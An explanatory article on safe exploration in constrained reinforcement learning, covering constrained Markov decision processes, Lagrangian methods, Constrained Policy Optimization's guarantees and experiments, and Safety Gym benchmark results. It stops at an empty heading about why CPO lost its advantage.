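# Safe exploration in constrained reinforcement learning and what it shows about restricting exploration

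## Constrained reinforcement learning and the question about exploration

Constrained reinforcement learning trains a computer program to act well while keeping some measured harm under a limit. For example, the program might steer a robot across a warehouse floor, earning credit for each parcel it delivers while a separate counter records each collision. Training looks for the behaviour that delivers the most parcels while keeping collisions within a limit set by the designer. Ordinary reinforcement learning has no such limit, and an untrained robot will collide with many objects before it delivers its first parcel.

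An agent of this kind learns only from what it tries, so a rule against trying certain things ought to limit what it learns. The amount and kind of learning it loses vary a good deal from case to case.

In reinforcement learning, an agent (the program that chooses) acts in an environment. At each step it observes a state, picks an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule by which it picks. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) defines a policy as a map from states to probability distributions over actions, so the choice of action may be random. The return is the total reward over an episode, which is one full run of the task, and many researchers give later rewards less weight. The agent learns by changing its policy to raise the expected return, without being shown the right action. Ray, Achiam and Amodei point out in *Benchmarking Safe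 Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the method suits problems where it is easier to score a behaviour than to produce a good one.

In reinforcement learning, exploration means trying actions whose consequences the agent does not yet know, and this is where the harm comes from. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a set of simulated robot tasks, gives the example of a factory arm learning to assemble widgets. At first the arm may flail at random, and someone may be standing next to it. If it learns only from the reward signal, it has to hit a person to learn that doing so is bad. Most of reinforcement learning's successes have come from simulators, where this does no damage. Ray and colleagues expected training to move into the real world for problems that simulators reproduce badly, such as interactions between people and machines.

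Ray and colleagues give two objections to the obvious remedy of subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever something unsafe happens. First, a designer cannot work out before training which penalty will produce which level of safety. The agent learns unsafe behaviour if the penalty is too small, and may fail to learn anything if it is too severe. Second, a fixed penalty does not guarantee safety during training, even if it eventually leads to a safe policy.

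### The constrained Markov decision process

The standard mathematical form of the problem is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a reward for each step, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the present state and action. The constrained version adds a cost, which is a signal separate from reward that counts unsafe events, and a budget $d$, the limit that the designer places on expected total cost per episode. The task is then

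$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)\le d .$$

Here $\pi$ is a policy, $J_r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t r_t\right]$ is its expected return and $J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t c_t\right]$ is its expected total cost. In the simplest case, $c_t$ is 1 if the agent does something unsafe at step $t$ and 0 otherwise, so $J_c$ is the expected number of unsafe steps in an episode. A designer with several safety concerns can give each one its own cost and budget. A policy violates a constraint if its expected cost exceeds the budget, and the constrained optimum is the highest expected return of any policy that satisfies every constraint.

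Ray and colleagues give two practical reasons to keep the reward and cost signals separate. They argue that safety requirements usually have a saturation point, beyond which reducing cost further makes the system no safer in any useful sense. In their view, a threshold on cost captures this, but a weighted sum of goals has no standard equivalent. They also conjecture that a cost function will transfer between tasks better than a reward function, since a rule against striking people applies whatever the robot is building.

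The framework predates concerns about robots exploring. Derman and Veinott (1972), in *Constrained Markov Decision Chains*, gave an algorithm for minimizing long-run average cost under linear constraints on how often each state and action occurs. Beutler and Ross (1985), in *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*, had in mind computer systems and networks, where an operator might want to limit how often crashes occur. Reinforcement learning researchers now cite Eitan Altman's 1999 book on constrained Markov decision processes. Its publisher, Routledge, describes it as a study of a controller with several objectives, such as delay, loss and throughput, who minimizes one cost subject to limits on others. The need came from telecommunications. In *Applications of Markov Decision Processes in Communication Networks*, Altman describes networks that carry voice, video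 and data together, each with its own bounds on delay and loss.

Achiam and colleagues note that linear programming finds the optimal policy when the model is finite and its probabilities are known. In that case, nobody has to run a policy to find out that it is bad. A learning agent has no such model. The formula above defines which policies are acceptable, but it doesn't restrict the policies an agent runs while it is learning. Safe exploration therefore needs a further requirement, and researchers have chosen different ones.

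### Two routes and a multiplier

Suppose an agent makes the same trip in every episode and can take a short or a long route. The short route earns 10 and incurs cost 1. The long route earns 6 and incurs cost 0. Expected cost must stay within a budget of 0.25. If the agent takes the short route with probability $p$, its expected return is $10p+6(1-p)=6+4p$ and its expected cost is $p$. Return increases with $p$, so the best feasible policy sets $p=0.25$ and earns 7 on average. Without the constraint, the agent would always take the short route and earn 10. The constraint therefore lowers the best expected return by 3. A better learning algorithm cannot recover this loss, because even an agent with full knowledge of both routes could earn only 7 within the budget.

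The coin toss in this solution is typical. Beutler and Ross proved that under a single limit on average cost, some optimal policy is either a fixed rule or a mixture of two fixed rules, chosen by tossing a biased coin. With $K$ such limits, according to *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*, an optimal policy never needs to randomize in more than $K$ states. Randomizing can be hard to defend in a product, though, when people ask why the machine did one thing on Monday and another on Tuesday. In this example, an agent that may not randomize has to take the long route every time and earns 6.

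A Lagrange multiplier restates the constrained problem in terms of a price. Write $\lambda$ for the price of one unit of cost, and let the agent maximize

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\bigl(J_c(\pi)-d\bigr).$$

At $\lambda=4$ the short route is worth $10-4=6$ after the penalty, the same as the long route, so the multiplier in this example is 4. The multiplier is also the amount of reward gained per unit of extra budget, so raising the budget by 0.1 raises the best return by 0.4. The agent loses 3 units of reward because it has to reduce its expected cost by 0.75, and each unit of reduction lowers the return by 4.

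The same arithmetic shows why no fixed penalty is enough. With a penalty of 3.9, the agent always takes the short route and incurs four times the permitted cost. With a penalty of 4.1, it never takes the short route and leaves the cost budget unused. At exactly 4, every mixture of routes earns the same penalized reward, so the agent has no reason to prefer taking the short route on one trip in four, as the designer wanted. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) explains more generally that the best multiplier is the right conversion factor between the two signals, but a policy that maximizes the merged reward may still fail to solve the constrained problem.

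Practical algorithms instead adjust the multiplier during training, raising it while cost exceeds the budget and lowering it when cost is below the budget. OpenAI explains this with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. The designer picks an acceptable collision rate and adjusts the fine until the car meets it, rather than guessing the fine at the start.

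Suppose, in the two-route example, that $\lambda$ starts at 0 and changes after each round of training by the cost minus the budget, and that the agent always takes whichever route currently scores higher. For six rounds it takes the short route, while $\lambda$ rises by 0.75 a round to 4.5. Then it switches to the long route, $\lambda$ falls by 0.25 a round, and the agent settles into a cycle of one short round to three long ones. Averaged over the cycle, a quarter of the trips are short, which is the correct share. But no single round has the right policy, because each either incurs four times the permitted cost or uses none of the budget. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* reports this kind of oscillation in a small simulation where the multiplier moved slowly relative to the policy. It recommends making the multiplier move faster than the policy, although its author had not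 seen a complete analysis of that remedy.

### Lower reward, slower learning, behaviours never found

The 3 units in the example are a loss of final reward, which the designer chose to accept by setting the budget at 0.25. An agent that has to learn the routes, rather than knowing them from the start, can also lose in other ways.

The agent may learn more slowly if it has to meet the constraint from the beginning. Suppose it needs forty trips down the short route before it can drive that route well. Without a constraint, it makes them in forty episodes. If it has to keep its average cost at 0.25 throughout, it needs about 160 episodes. Its final return is still 7, so comparing final returns would not reveal the delay.

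The agent may also never find a behaviour at all. Suppose the example had a bridge, a third route that earns 12 at cost 0 but that the agent can see only from the short route. The constrained optimum would then be 12 under any budget, even zero, because an agent that knew where the bridge was could reach it at cost 0. The constraint would not reduce a perfect learner's return. But an agent that was never allowed onto the short route would never see the bridge, and would keep earning 6 however long it trained. Its record would look exemplary, with no unsafe events and a steady return. The shortfall would show up only if somebody worked out the optimum independently or ran a second agent that explored more freely.

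These losses can all appear as the same low score. Ray and colleagues recommend judging a training run by the final policy's return, whether that policy keeps to the budget, and the cost rate, which is the total cost incurred during training divided by the number of environment steps. These are sensible measures, but they alone can't show why a constrained agent scores below an unconstrained one. The constraint may make a lower score unavoidable, training may have stopped too early, or the agent may have missed a behaviour. Sample-complexity bounds, which are theorems about how many interactions a learner needs to get close to the optimum, address the speed of learning.

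A constraint need not slow learning down, either. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, argue that hard limits can help, because a learner that has identified the unsafe states and actions can search a smaller set for good performance. This is plausible for the plain two-route problem, where a ban leaves only one route to learn. The argument fails in the version with the bridge, where the ban shortens the search but also removes the learner's only view of the best route. Whether a smaller search helps depends on what the designer excluded from it.

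### How strict the rule is, and when it applies

Constraints vary widely in strength. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven common formulations, from a limit on expected total cost to a threshold that the agent may not exceed at any step. The differences that matter most for exploration are between limiting average cost, forbidding every unsafe event, and constraining only the final policy.

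A limit on average cost still allows individual accidents. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines learning as safe if every policy the agent runs has an expected cost of at most $d$, and notes that this does not guarantee a cost below $d$ in every episode. At its optimum, the two-route agent has an unsafe trip one day in four and still satisfies its constraint.

A ban on every unsafe event has to hold with probability one. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) associates step-by-step limits of this strength with planetary exploration and healthcare, where a single failure may be unacceptable. Some designers enforce a ban with a safety filter, which replaces any proposed action that would put the agent on a path to failure. One intermediate rule, from Castellano and colleagues, allows up to a fixed number of units of damage in each episode, so the agent has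 to remember how much it has used. In their toy problem, one action earns reward and does damage, while the other ends the episode. The best policy takes the damaging action exactly as often as the limit permits and then stops. An agent without a memory cannot do this and can only stay safe by stopping at once, which earns the least.

A rule that applies only to the final policy doesn't restrict what the agent does during training. Many methods work this way in practice, whatever their designers intended. Castellano and colleagues write that the usual multiplier methods typically guarantee compliance only in the limit, and that the number of violations during training may be unbounded.

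For the original two routes, without the bridge, the rules compare as follows.

| Rule | Highest final return | Expected unsafe trips in 1,000 training episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Average budget of 0.25 from the first episode | 7 | at most 250 |
| Ban on every unsafe event from the first episode | 6 | 0 |
| Average budget of 0.25 on the final policy only | 7 | up to 1,000 |

An evaluation of only the finished agent could not distinguish the top row from the bottom one, although they may differ by 750 unsafe trips. With the bridge in place, when the ban applies matters even more. If a total ban applies only to the final policy, the agent can explore the short route, find the bridge and finish at 12 with no further unsafe events. If the same ban applies from the first episode, the agent stays at 6.

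Limits on average cost and limits on the probability of unsafe events are related but not interchangeable. When cost counts unsafe steps, the chance of any unsafe step in an episode is at most the expected number of such steps, an inequality that Wachi and colleagues use to connect the formulations. A budget of 0.25 thus keeps the chance of an unsafe episode at or below 25 per cent, while a budget of 5 does not limit it at all. However, a low chance of an unsafe episode does not guarantee a low expected cost. If 99 per cent of a policy's episodes are safe and the rest each contain 100 unsafe steps, its expected cost is 1, four times a budget of 0.25. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a limit on the probability of unsafe events from a suitably designed limit on cumulative cost, and also notes that the two are not equivalent. A designer who wants accidents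 to be rare but sets a cost budget may therefore rule out acceptable policies.

### Curricula with no final task

A curriculum is a sequence of training tasks, chosen by hand or by an algorithm, that is meant to make later tasks learnable. A walking robot, for example, might practise on flat ground before it meets stairs. An open-ended curriculum has no last task. New tasks keep appearing during training, and the aim is a growing range of skills rather than a high score on one problem fixed in advance. A skill may then be valuable mainly because it makes other skills reachable, in which case it is called a stepping stone. The bridge example shows why someone might fear that constraints defeat the purpose of such a curriculum. If we consider only the two known routes, a ban from the first episode seems to sacrifice little, since it loses just one more unit of reward than the average budget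 does. But the ban also keeps the agent from discovering another route, worth twice the reward it ends up with. If later tasks build on earlier skills, missing one skill could keep the agent from ever attempting many later tasks, and without a final task there is no fixed optimum to compare against that would reveal the loss. This fear is not decisive, because a robot that wrecks itself on an early task will not reach the later ones either.

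## Constrained Policy Optimization and its guarantee during training

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) is designed to keep every policy an agent runs during training close to its cost budget, not just the final one. Achiam and colleagues developed it for neural network policies, and they present it as the first general-purpose algorithm to guarantee near-compliance at each update, whereas multiplier methods guarantee it only in the limit.

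### Predicting the cost of a policy that has never run

A neural network policy has thousands of adjustable parameters, so training improves it through small changes. In round $k$, the agent runs its current policy $\pi_k$, collects data, and moves to a nearby policy $\pi_{k+1}$. Ideally, it would pick the nearby policy with the highest return among those whose cost is within the budget. But the data come from $\pi_k$, and running every candidate to measure its cost would cause the harm that the budget is meant to limit.

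CPO predicts the cost instead, using advantages. The cost advantage $A_c^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the extra cost the agent should expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows $\pi$, compared with following $\pi$ throughout. The reward advantage $A_r^{\pi}$ is the same quantity for reward. An exact identity connects the costs of any two policies:

$$J_c(\pi')-J_c(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi'},\,a\sim\pi'}\left[A_c^{\pi}(s,a)\right].$$

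Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number just below 1 that weights an event $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, and $d^{\pi'}$ is the distribution of states that $\pi'$ visits, weighted the same way. Achiam and colleagues discount costs as well as rewards, so the budget in their theory limits the discounted total cost.

CPO cannot compute this average from the old data, because the average is over states that the new policy would visit. It uses the states that the old policy visited instead. This makes almost no difference when the policy changes very little, but it can be badly wrong when the change is large. For example, a robot that has just learned to run reaches places it never went while shuffling, and the old data contain nothing about the cost there. Achiam and colleagues proved that the error is at most proportional to the average difference between the two policies' choices of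 action, so CPO needs to limit that difference.

The limit is called a trust region, and CPO takes it from Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), an existing algorithm for unconstrained problems. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another and is zero when they are identical. Averaged over the visited states, the divergence of the new policy from the old may not exceed a step size $\delta$. The full update is then

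$$\begin{aligned}\pi_{k+1}=\arg\max_{\pi}\;&\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_k},\,a\sim\pi}\left[A_r^{\pi_k}(s,a)\right]\\ \text{subject to}\;\;&J_c(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_k},\,a\sim\pi}\left[A_c^{\pi_k}(s,a)\right]\le d,\\ &\bar D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)\le\delta .\end{aligned}$$

The same paper derives a stricter update, which adds a penalty to the predicted cost for any departure from the old policy. If the starting policy meets the cost limit, this version would stay within the limit at every update. However, the penalty is so large when $\gamma$ is close to 1 that the policy might barely change, so CPO gives up exact compliance to allow larger updates.

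### One update, step by step

The agent runs $\pi_k$ for a batch of 50,000 or 100,000 steps, and CPO estimates the advantages and the present cost from that batch. It then replaces the objective and the budget with straight-line approximations and the KL limit with a quadratic one. Write $x$ for the change in the network's parameters, $g$ and $b$ for the gradients of predicted reward and cost, $H$ for the curvature matrix of the KL divergence, and $c=J_c(\pi_k)-d$ for the amount by which the present policy exceeds its budget. The problem becomes

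$$\max_x\; g^{\top}x\quad\text{subject to}\quad c+b^{\top}x\le 0,\qquad \tfrac12\,x^{\top}Hx\le\delta .$$

The trust region is now an ellipsoid around the current parameters, and the budget is a flat boundary that may cut through it. If the whole ellipsoid lies on the permitted side, CPO takes the same step as TRPO would. If the boundary cuts through the ellipsoid, CPO takes the best step in the permitted part.

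With a single constraint, a formula gives both the solution and a Lagrange multiplier on cost. CPO computes this multiplier from scratch at every update, so it does not lag behind the policy as it did for the two-route agent in the introduction. Its accuracy still depends on the accuracy of the cost estimate.

Estimation errors can still leave the agent with a policy so far over budget that the whole ellipsoid lies on the forbidden side. CPO then runs a recovery step,

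$$x=-\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{b^{\top}H^{-1}b}}\;H^{-1}b ,$$

which moves to the edge of the trust region in the direction that cuts predicted cost most, and ignores reward altogether.

CPO finishes each update with a line search. Because its linear approximations can be inaccurate, it checks the proposed step against sampled estimates of cost and KL divergence, and shortens the step until both are within their limits. This check uses the old batch, so it only predicts the new policy's cost, and the true cost isn't known until the agent has run that policy for another batch.

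Achiam and colleagues also added a safety margin they call cost shaping. A second network, trained alongside the policy, predicts the probability that the agent will enter an unsafe state within the next 5 steps (20 for the more complex robots). CPO adds this probability to the cost and keeps the sum under the limit. An agent that is likely to enter an unsafe state therefore incurs some cost before it does.

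### How loose the guarantee is

If an agent could carry out the full update exactly, the cost of the new policy would satisfy

$$J_c(\pi_{k+1})\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},\qquad \epsilon=\max_s\left|\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{k+1}}\left[A_c^{\pi_k}(s,a)\right]\right| .$$

The second term is the worst possible overshoot. It grows with the square root of the step size, so making $\delta$ a hundred times smaller reduces the factor $\sqrt{2\delta}$ only tenfold. The quantity $\epsilon$ is the largest change in expected future cost, in any state, from letting the new policy choose one action and then returning to the old policy. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ is squared because costs add up over roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, and the new policy drifts away from the states in the old data over those same steps.

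Achiam and colleagues used $\delta=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.995$ in their experiments. The table keeps that $\delta$ and varies $\gamma$. Its second column gives the maximum discounted cost of any policy, which is incurred by an agent that is unsafe at every step, at one unit per step.

| $\gamma$ | Largest possible cost | Allowed overshoot when $\epsilon=1$ | $\epsilon$ at which the overshoot equals the largest possible cost |
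|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 12.7 | 0.79 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1,400 | 0.071 |
| 0.995 | 200 | 5,629 | 0.036 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 141,280 | 0.0071 |

In the setting from the experiments, with a budget of 10 and $\epsilon=0.1$, the bound allows a cost of 573, although an agent that was unsafe at every step would incur only 200. The bound rules out nothing unless $\epsilon$ is below about 0.034. A single state where the new policy's choice of action raises the expected number of later unsafe steps by 0.04 is enough to make the guarantee meaningless.

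The bound's $\epsilon$ is zero for an unchanged policy and tends to shrink as the steps get smaller, so the true worst case is milder than it would be with a fixed $\epsilon$. But the trust region limits the average change over visited states, while $\epsilon$ is a maximum over all states. A state that the agent reaches once in ten thousand steps barely affects the average, so the policy can change a lot in these rarely visited states, which an exploring agent knows least about.

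The bound also does not cover the recovery step, and it assumes exact expectations and an exact solution, while the working algorithm uses samples and approximations. The bound gives a good reason to take small steps, but experiments are needed to show whether an agent stays near its budget in practice.

### The circle and gather experiments

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on two simulated tasks. In the circle task, a robot earns reward for moving quickly around a large circle and incurs a cost of 1 for every step it spends outside a narrow, unwalled strip through the middle. The circle has a radius of 15 for the simplest robot and 10 for the others, and the strip extends 2.5 or 3 to either side of the centre line, so between 11 and 19 per cent of the circle lies inside the strip. The best permitted path follows two straight segments instead of the circle. In the gather task, the robot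 earns 10 for each apple it collects and incurs a cost of 1 for each bomb.

The robots were a point mass with two controls, a four-legged "ant" with eight, and a simple humanoid with ten. The humanoid did only the circle task.

| Task and body | Steps per episode | Budget | Steps per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle, point | 50–65 | 5 | 50,000 |
| Circle, ant | 500 | 10 | 100,000 |
| Circle, humanoid | 1,000 | 10 | 50,000 |
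| Gather, point | 15 | 0.1 | 50,000 |
| Gather, ant | 500 | 0.2 | 100,000 |

A budget of 0.1 allows about one bomb in ten episodes. Each update for the point robot in the gather task uses some 3,300 episodes, so a fully compliant agent may collect about 330 bombs before its policy changes once. That many failures would be tolerable in a simulator but not in a factory.

Achiam and colleagues compared CPO with TRPO, which ignores cost, with a multiplier method (the paper calls it primal-dual optimization), and with fixed penalties. All of them used the same trust region. They ran each point-robot experiment with 5 random seeds and the others with 10, and reported learning curves rather than final scores.

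TRPO's highest-reward behaviour exceeded the cost limit in every environment, so the constraints forced a trade-off between reward and cost. CPO brought cost to about the limit in every environment and kept it there, almost exactly in the two simplest, the point robot's circle and gather tasks. For most tasks, the plotted cost includes the safety margin. In a separate test on the ant that measured the true cost, CPO without the margin came close to meeting the limit, and adding the margin removed nearly all of the remaining excess.

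Neither fixed penalty worked on the ant's circle task. With a penalty of 1 per unit of cost, the ant pursued reward and incurred very large costs. Raising the penalty to 5 kept its cost to a minimum, but the ant never learned to earn any reward, whereas the two-route agent still earned 6 when its penalty was too high. The constraint did not rule out earning reward, because an ant can earn some without leaving the strip, and CPO learned to earn reward on the same task. The early penalties probably taught the ant to keep still before it had moved enough to learn that moving earns reward. If so, the severe penalty not only lowered the reward on offer but also kept the ant from finding a behaviour that the budget allowed.

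The multiplier method usually ended with a policy that satisfied the constraint, but it did not always satisfy the constraint during training. On the ant's circle task, it stayed roughly within the limit until about update 350, some 35 million steps into training, when the ant learned to run and the constraint cost jumped. The multiplier had settled at a value that suited a slow ant, and once the ant could run, the correct value rose faster than the algorithm could adjust. Achiam and colleagues also tried a very high initial multiplier of 1,000 with the point robot, which secured compliance but could reduce the return substantially. They add that even this might fail on other tasks, because the multiplier would have to come down eventually and the agent could learn a dangerous skill afterwards.

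CPO generally kept closer to the budget than the multiplier method, with no apparent loss of return. In his doctoral thesis, *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Achiam (2021) later limited this claim to "these experiments" and described the comparisons as qualitative. He also said that the story is complicated, since CPO had by then done poorly against multiplier methods on Safety Gym.

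CPO also did less well when other researchers reran it. In *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization*, Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020) trained point and ant robots on the same two tasks to compare CPO with their own algorithm, one of several later trust-region variants. Their algorithm first improves reward, then moves to the nearest policy that satisfies the constraints. At equal reward, CPO accumulated 66 times as much constraint violation as their algorithm on the point robot's circle task and 15 times as much on its gather task. They point to CPO's recovery step, which may slow learning because it optimizes only for lower cost.

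Yang and colleagues may have made compliance harder for CPO, though, by using $\delta=0.0001$ for every algorithm, a hundredth of the original value. This trust region reaches only a tenth as far, so exceeding the budget by a tenth as much is enough to put every compliant policy out of reach and trigger recovery. Their curves also show undiscounted cost, whereas most of the original ones show cost with the safety margin added. The rerun is good evidence that CPO's compliance depends on its settings, but weaker evidence of how CPO performs with its original settings.

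### Slower change and excluded behaviour

CPO restricts an agent with a trust region and a budget, which are easy to confuse because both keep the agent close to what it already does. Suppose the two-route agent now takes the short route on 5 per cent of its trips, with a budget of 0.25 and $\delta=0.01$. The trust region lets it raise that share to about 8 per cent in one update, then to 13, 17 and 23. A fifth update could take it to 29 per cent, but the budget stops it at 25. Without the budget, the agent would continue in small steps until it always took the short route. If we instead removed only the trust region, it would go to 25 per cent in one update, provided that its cost estimates stayed accurate over so large a change.

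A trust region alone therefore delays a behaviour but does not prevent it. It applies equally to safe and dangerous behaviours, so a robot has to learn a harmless new gait as gradually as a harmful one. Unconstrained agents trained with TRPO have the same delay, so it should not be attributed to safety measures. Researchers accept it because a single bad update can ruin a neural network policy.

TRPO and CPO used the same $\delta$ in the 2017 experiments, so the difference between their results comes from the budget and the method of enforcing it. Part of that difference was unavoidable because most of the circle lies outside the strip. The size of any avoidable loss is unknown because the paper does not independently report the constrained optimum. Achiam and colleagues also did not vary $\delta$ under a fixed budget, so they did not measure the delay caused by the trust region.

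The budget may also affect how widely the agent explores. CPO offers no bonus for trying something new. Its agents explore because they draw each action at random from a bell curve centered on the network's output. Training adjusts the curve's width separately, so it is the same in every state. Near the edge of the strip, random movements can incur cost. Narrowing the curve is one way to avoid them, but it also makes the robot explore less in the middle, where it could do so safely. The published curves show reward and cost but not the width, so this effect is plausible but unmeasured.

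Together, the trust region and the cost budget can keep CPO from reaching a policy that it could reach under either limit alone. For example, an ant might have two gaits that comply with the budget, a slow walk and a fast run with tight turns, while every gait in between overshoots the strip. TRPO could pass through the intermediate gaits. An algorithm with a budget but no trust region could switch directly to the fast gait if it somehow knew about it. CPO has to find a series of small changes whose predicted cost stays within budget at every step. There may be no such series, in which case the ant would keep walking slowly however long it trained.

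The circle and gather tasks do not appear to contain a trap of this kind. The multiplier method went well over budget when its ant learned to run, so it could use policies that CPO is built to avoid, but its return was not clearly higher. On these tasks, a learner that stayed near its budget could do about as well as one that did not. But both tasks reward a single skill, and neither hides a better option behind one that exceeds the budget, as the short route hid the bridge in the introduction.

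## What Safety Gym measured

The 2017 tests of CPO covered two tasks, and the results were mostly learning curves that readers had to compare by eye. Ray and colleagues released Safety Gym in November 2019, with more tasks and a common way to score them. They measured how much less reward agents earned across 18 tasks when they learned under a cost budget.

### Robots, tasks and clutter

Safety Gym simulates one of three robots on an open floor among things it should not touch. Point has one control for turning and one for moving forwards or backwards. Car has two separately driven wheels, so it has to coordinate both controls even to go straight. Doggo has four legs with three controls each. Its designers built it to stay upright and travel some distance when it moves randomly, so it doesn't have to learn to stand first.

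Each robot can attempt three tasks. In Goal it moves to a marked circle, in Button it presses whichever of several buttons is highlighted, and in Push it pushes a box into a marked circle. Each time the robot succeeds, a new target appears, until the episode ends after 1,000 steps. The robot earns a large reward for each success and small rewards for progress towards the target, so it doesn't have to find its first target by luck.

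The clutter includes hazards (circles on the floor that the robot can drive through but should not), fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons, and moving objects called gremlins. The cost signal is 1 for any step in which the robot does something unsafe and 0 otherwise, however many things it touches. Level 0 has nothing unsafe, level 1 has some clutter, and level 2 has a lot. In the Goal task, level 1 has hazards and one vase that the robot can hit without penalty, while level 2 has more hazards and several vases that it is penalized for hitting. Three robots, three tasks and two cluttered levels give 18 constrained environments. Another nine environments, at level 0, let researchers check whether a robot can learn the task at all.

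Safety Gym randomizes the layout before every episode, so an agent has to learn to avoid clutter in general rather than memorize one safe path. The agent senses its surroundings through coarse distance readings for each kind of object.

The researcher chooses the budget. Ray and colleagues set it at 25 per episode, which lets the robot be unsafe in 2.5 per cent of its steps. This became a convention, and *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) uses the same limit for its versions of the Goal task.

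The Safety Gym experiments ran for 10 million steps with the Point and Car robots and 100 million with Doggo, using three random seeds per environment. The five algorithms were TRPO, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), TRPO-Lagrangian, PPO-Lagrangian, and CPO. TRPO and PPO ignore cost. Like TRPO, PPO keeps each policy close to the last, but it enforces this only approximately. The Lagrangian versions add a Lagrange multiplier that adjusts during training.

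### Three measurements and a common scale

Return and cost at the end of training describe only the finished agent. To measure safety during training, Ray and colleagues chose the cost rate, which is the average cost per step over the whole run. They expected some disagreement, since a researcher could instead count only the cost above the budget. They argue that all cost should count because equal amounts of it usually mean equal amounts of risk. They prefer a rate to a total because it allows comparison between runs of different lengths. It is also easy to check against the budget. If episodes last 1,000 steps and the budget is 25, the average training episode stayed within budget if the cost rate is at most 0.025.

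"Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning" acknowledges that the measure has weaknesses. An agent that alternates between episodes with a cost of 50 and episodes with a cost of 0 has the same cost rate as one that always incurs 25. Early harm also affects the cost rate less in a longer run. Suppose an agent incurs a cost of 100 in each of its first 1,000 episodes and 10 in each one after that. Its cost rate is 0.055 after 2,000 episodes, more than twice the target. After 10,000 episodes it is 0.019, which meets the target even though the number of early accidents hasn't changed.

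Returns and costs differ greatly between tasks, so Ray and colleagues needed a common scale before they could average them. For each environment $E$, they used the results of unconstrained PPO as units. If PPO finishes with return $J_r^E$, cost $J_c^E$ and cost rate $\rho_c^E$, another agent scores

$$\bar J_r=\frac{J_r}{J_r^E},\qquad \bar M_c=\frac{\max(0,\;J_c-d)}{\max(\varepsilon,\;J_c^E-d)},\qquad \bar\rho_c=\frac{\rho_c}{\rho_c^E},$$

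where $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$ only prevents division by zero. Say PPO earns 20 at a cost of 75, and a constrained agent earns 5 at a cost of 30. The constrained agent's normalized return is 0.25. Its normalized violation is 0.1, because it exceeds the budget by 5 where PPO exceeds it by 50.

Runs that finish under budget do not offset runs that exceed it. If one run ends at a cost of 24 and another at 26, the average violation is slightly above zero even though the average cost equals the budget of 25. Scores of 0.02 or 0.03 are therefore consistent with an algorithm whose costs fall slightly above and below its budget.

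Safety Gym's comparison rules rank any agent that exceeds the cost limit below every agent that stays within it, regardless of return. Among agents within the limit, one beats another if it has a higher return or a lower cost rate and is no worse on the other measure.

### How much return the agents kept

Averaged over all 18 constrained environments, the scores at the end of training were as follows.

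| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian removed nearly all of the excess cost and earned between a quarter and a third of PPO's return. Unconstrained TRPO earned more than PPO, and TRPO-Lagrangian kept about 30 per cent of TRPO's return.

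These averages combine very different results.

| Environments | PPO-Lagrangian return | TRPO-Lagrangian return | CPO return | CPO violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 0.354 | 0.509 | 0.946 | 0.757 |
| Level 2 | 0.126 | 0.153 | 0.621 | 0.428 |
| Point | 0.348 | 0.565 | 1.005 | 0.353 |
| Car | 0.373 | 0.374 | 0.794 | 0.361 |
| Doggo | 0.0 | 0.054 | 0.552 | 1.065 |

Constrained agents lost more return when the clutter was denser. PPO-Lagrangian kept about a third of PPO's return at level 1 and about an eighth at level 2, and TRPO-Lagrangian's share fell from a half to less than a sixth. But the constraint was also tighter in effect at level 2. Unconstrained agents incur much more cost there, and the budget stayed at 25, so a constrained agent had to change its behavior more. The longer detours around the clutter may account for the whole drop, or the agents may also have been worse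 at finding them.

Comparing TRPO, CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian on the Point robot gives a rough idea of how the loss of return grows as violations are reduced. TRPO had a return of 1.436 and a violation of 0.975. CPO's violation was 0.62 lower and its return 0.43 lower. TRPO-Lagrangian's violation was another 0.34 below CPO's, and its return another 0.44 below. Going from CPO to TRPO-Lagrangian therefore lost nearly twice as much return per unit of violation removed as going from TRPO to CPO. Some of that difference may come from the algorithms themselves, but we'd expect the loss per unit to rise if agents first give up the risks that add least to their return.

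Safety constraints also lower scores less on the set of six environments that Ray and colleagues recommend for researchers with too little computing power to run all 18. PPO-Lagrangian scores 0.38 on this set and TRPO-Lagrangian 0.565, well above their averages over the full 18. Five of the six environments are at level 1, four use Point, and only one uses Doggo.

### Why CPO lost its advantage

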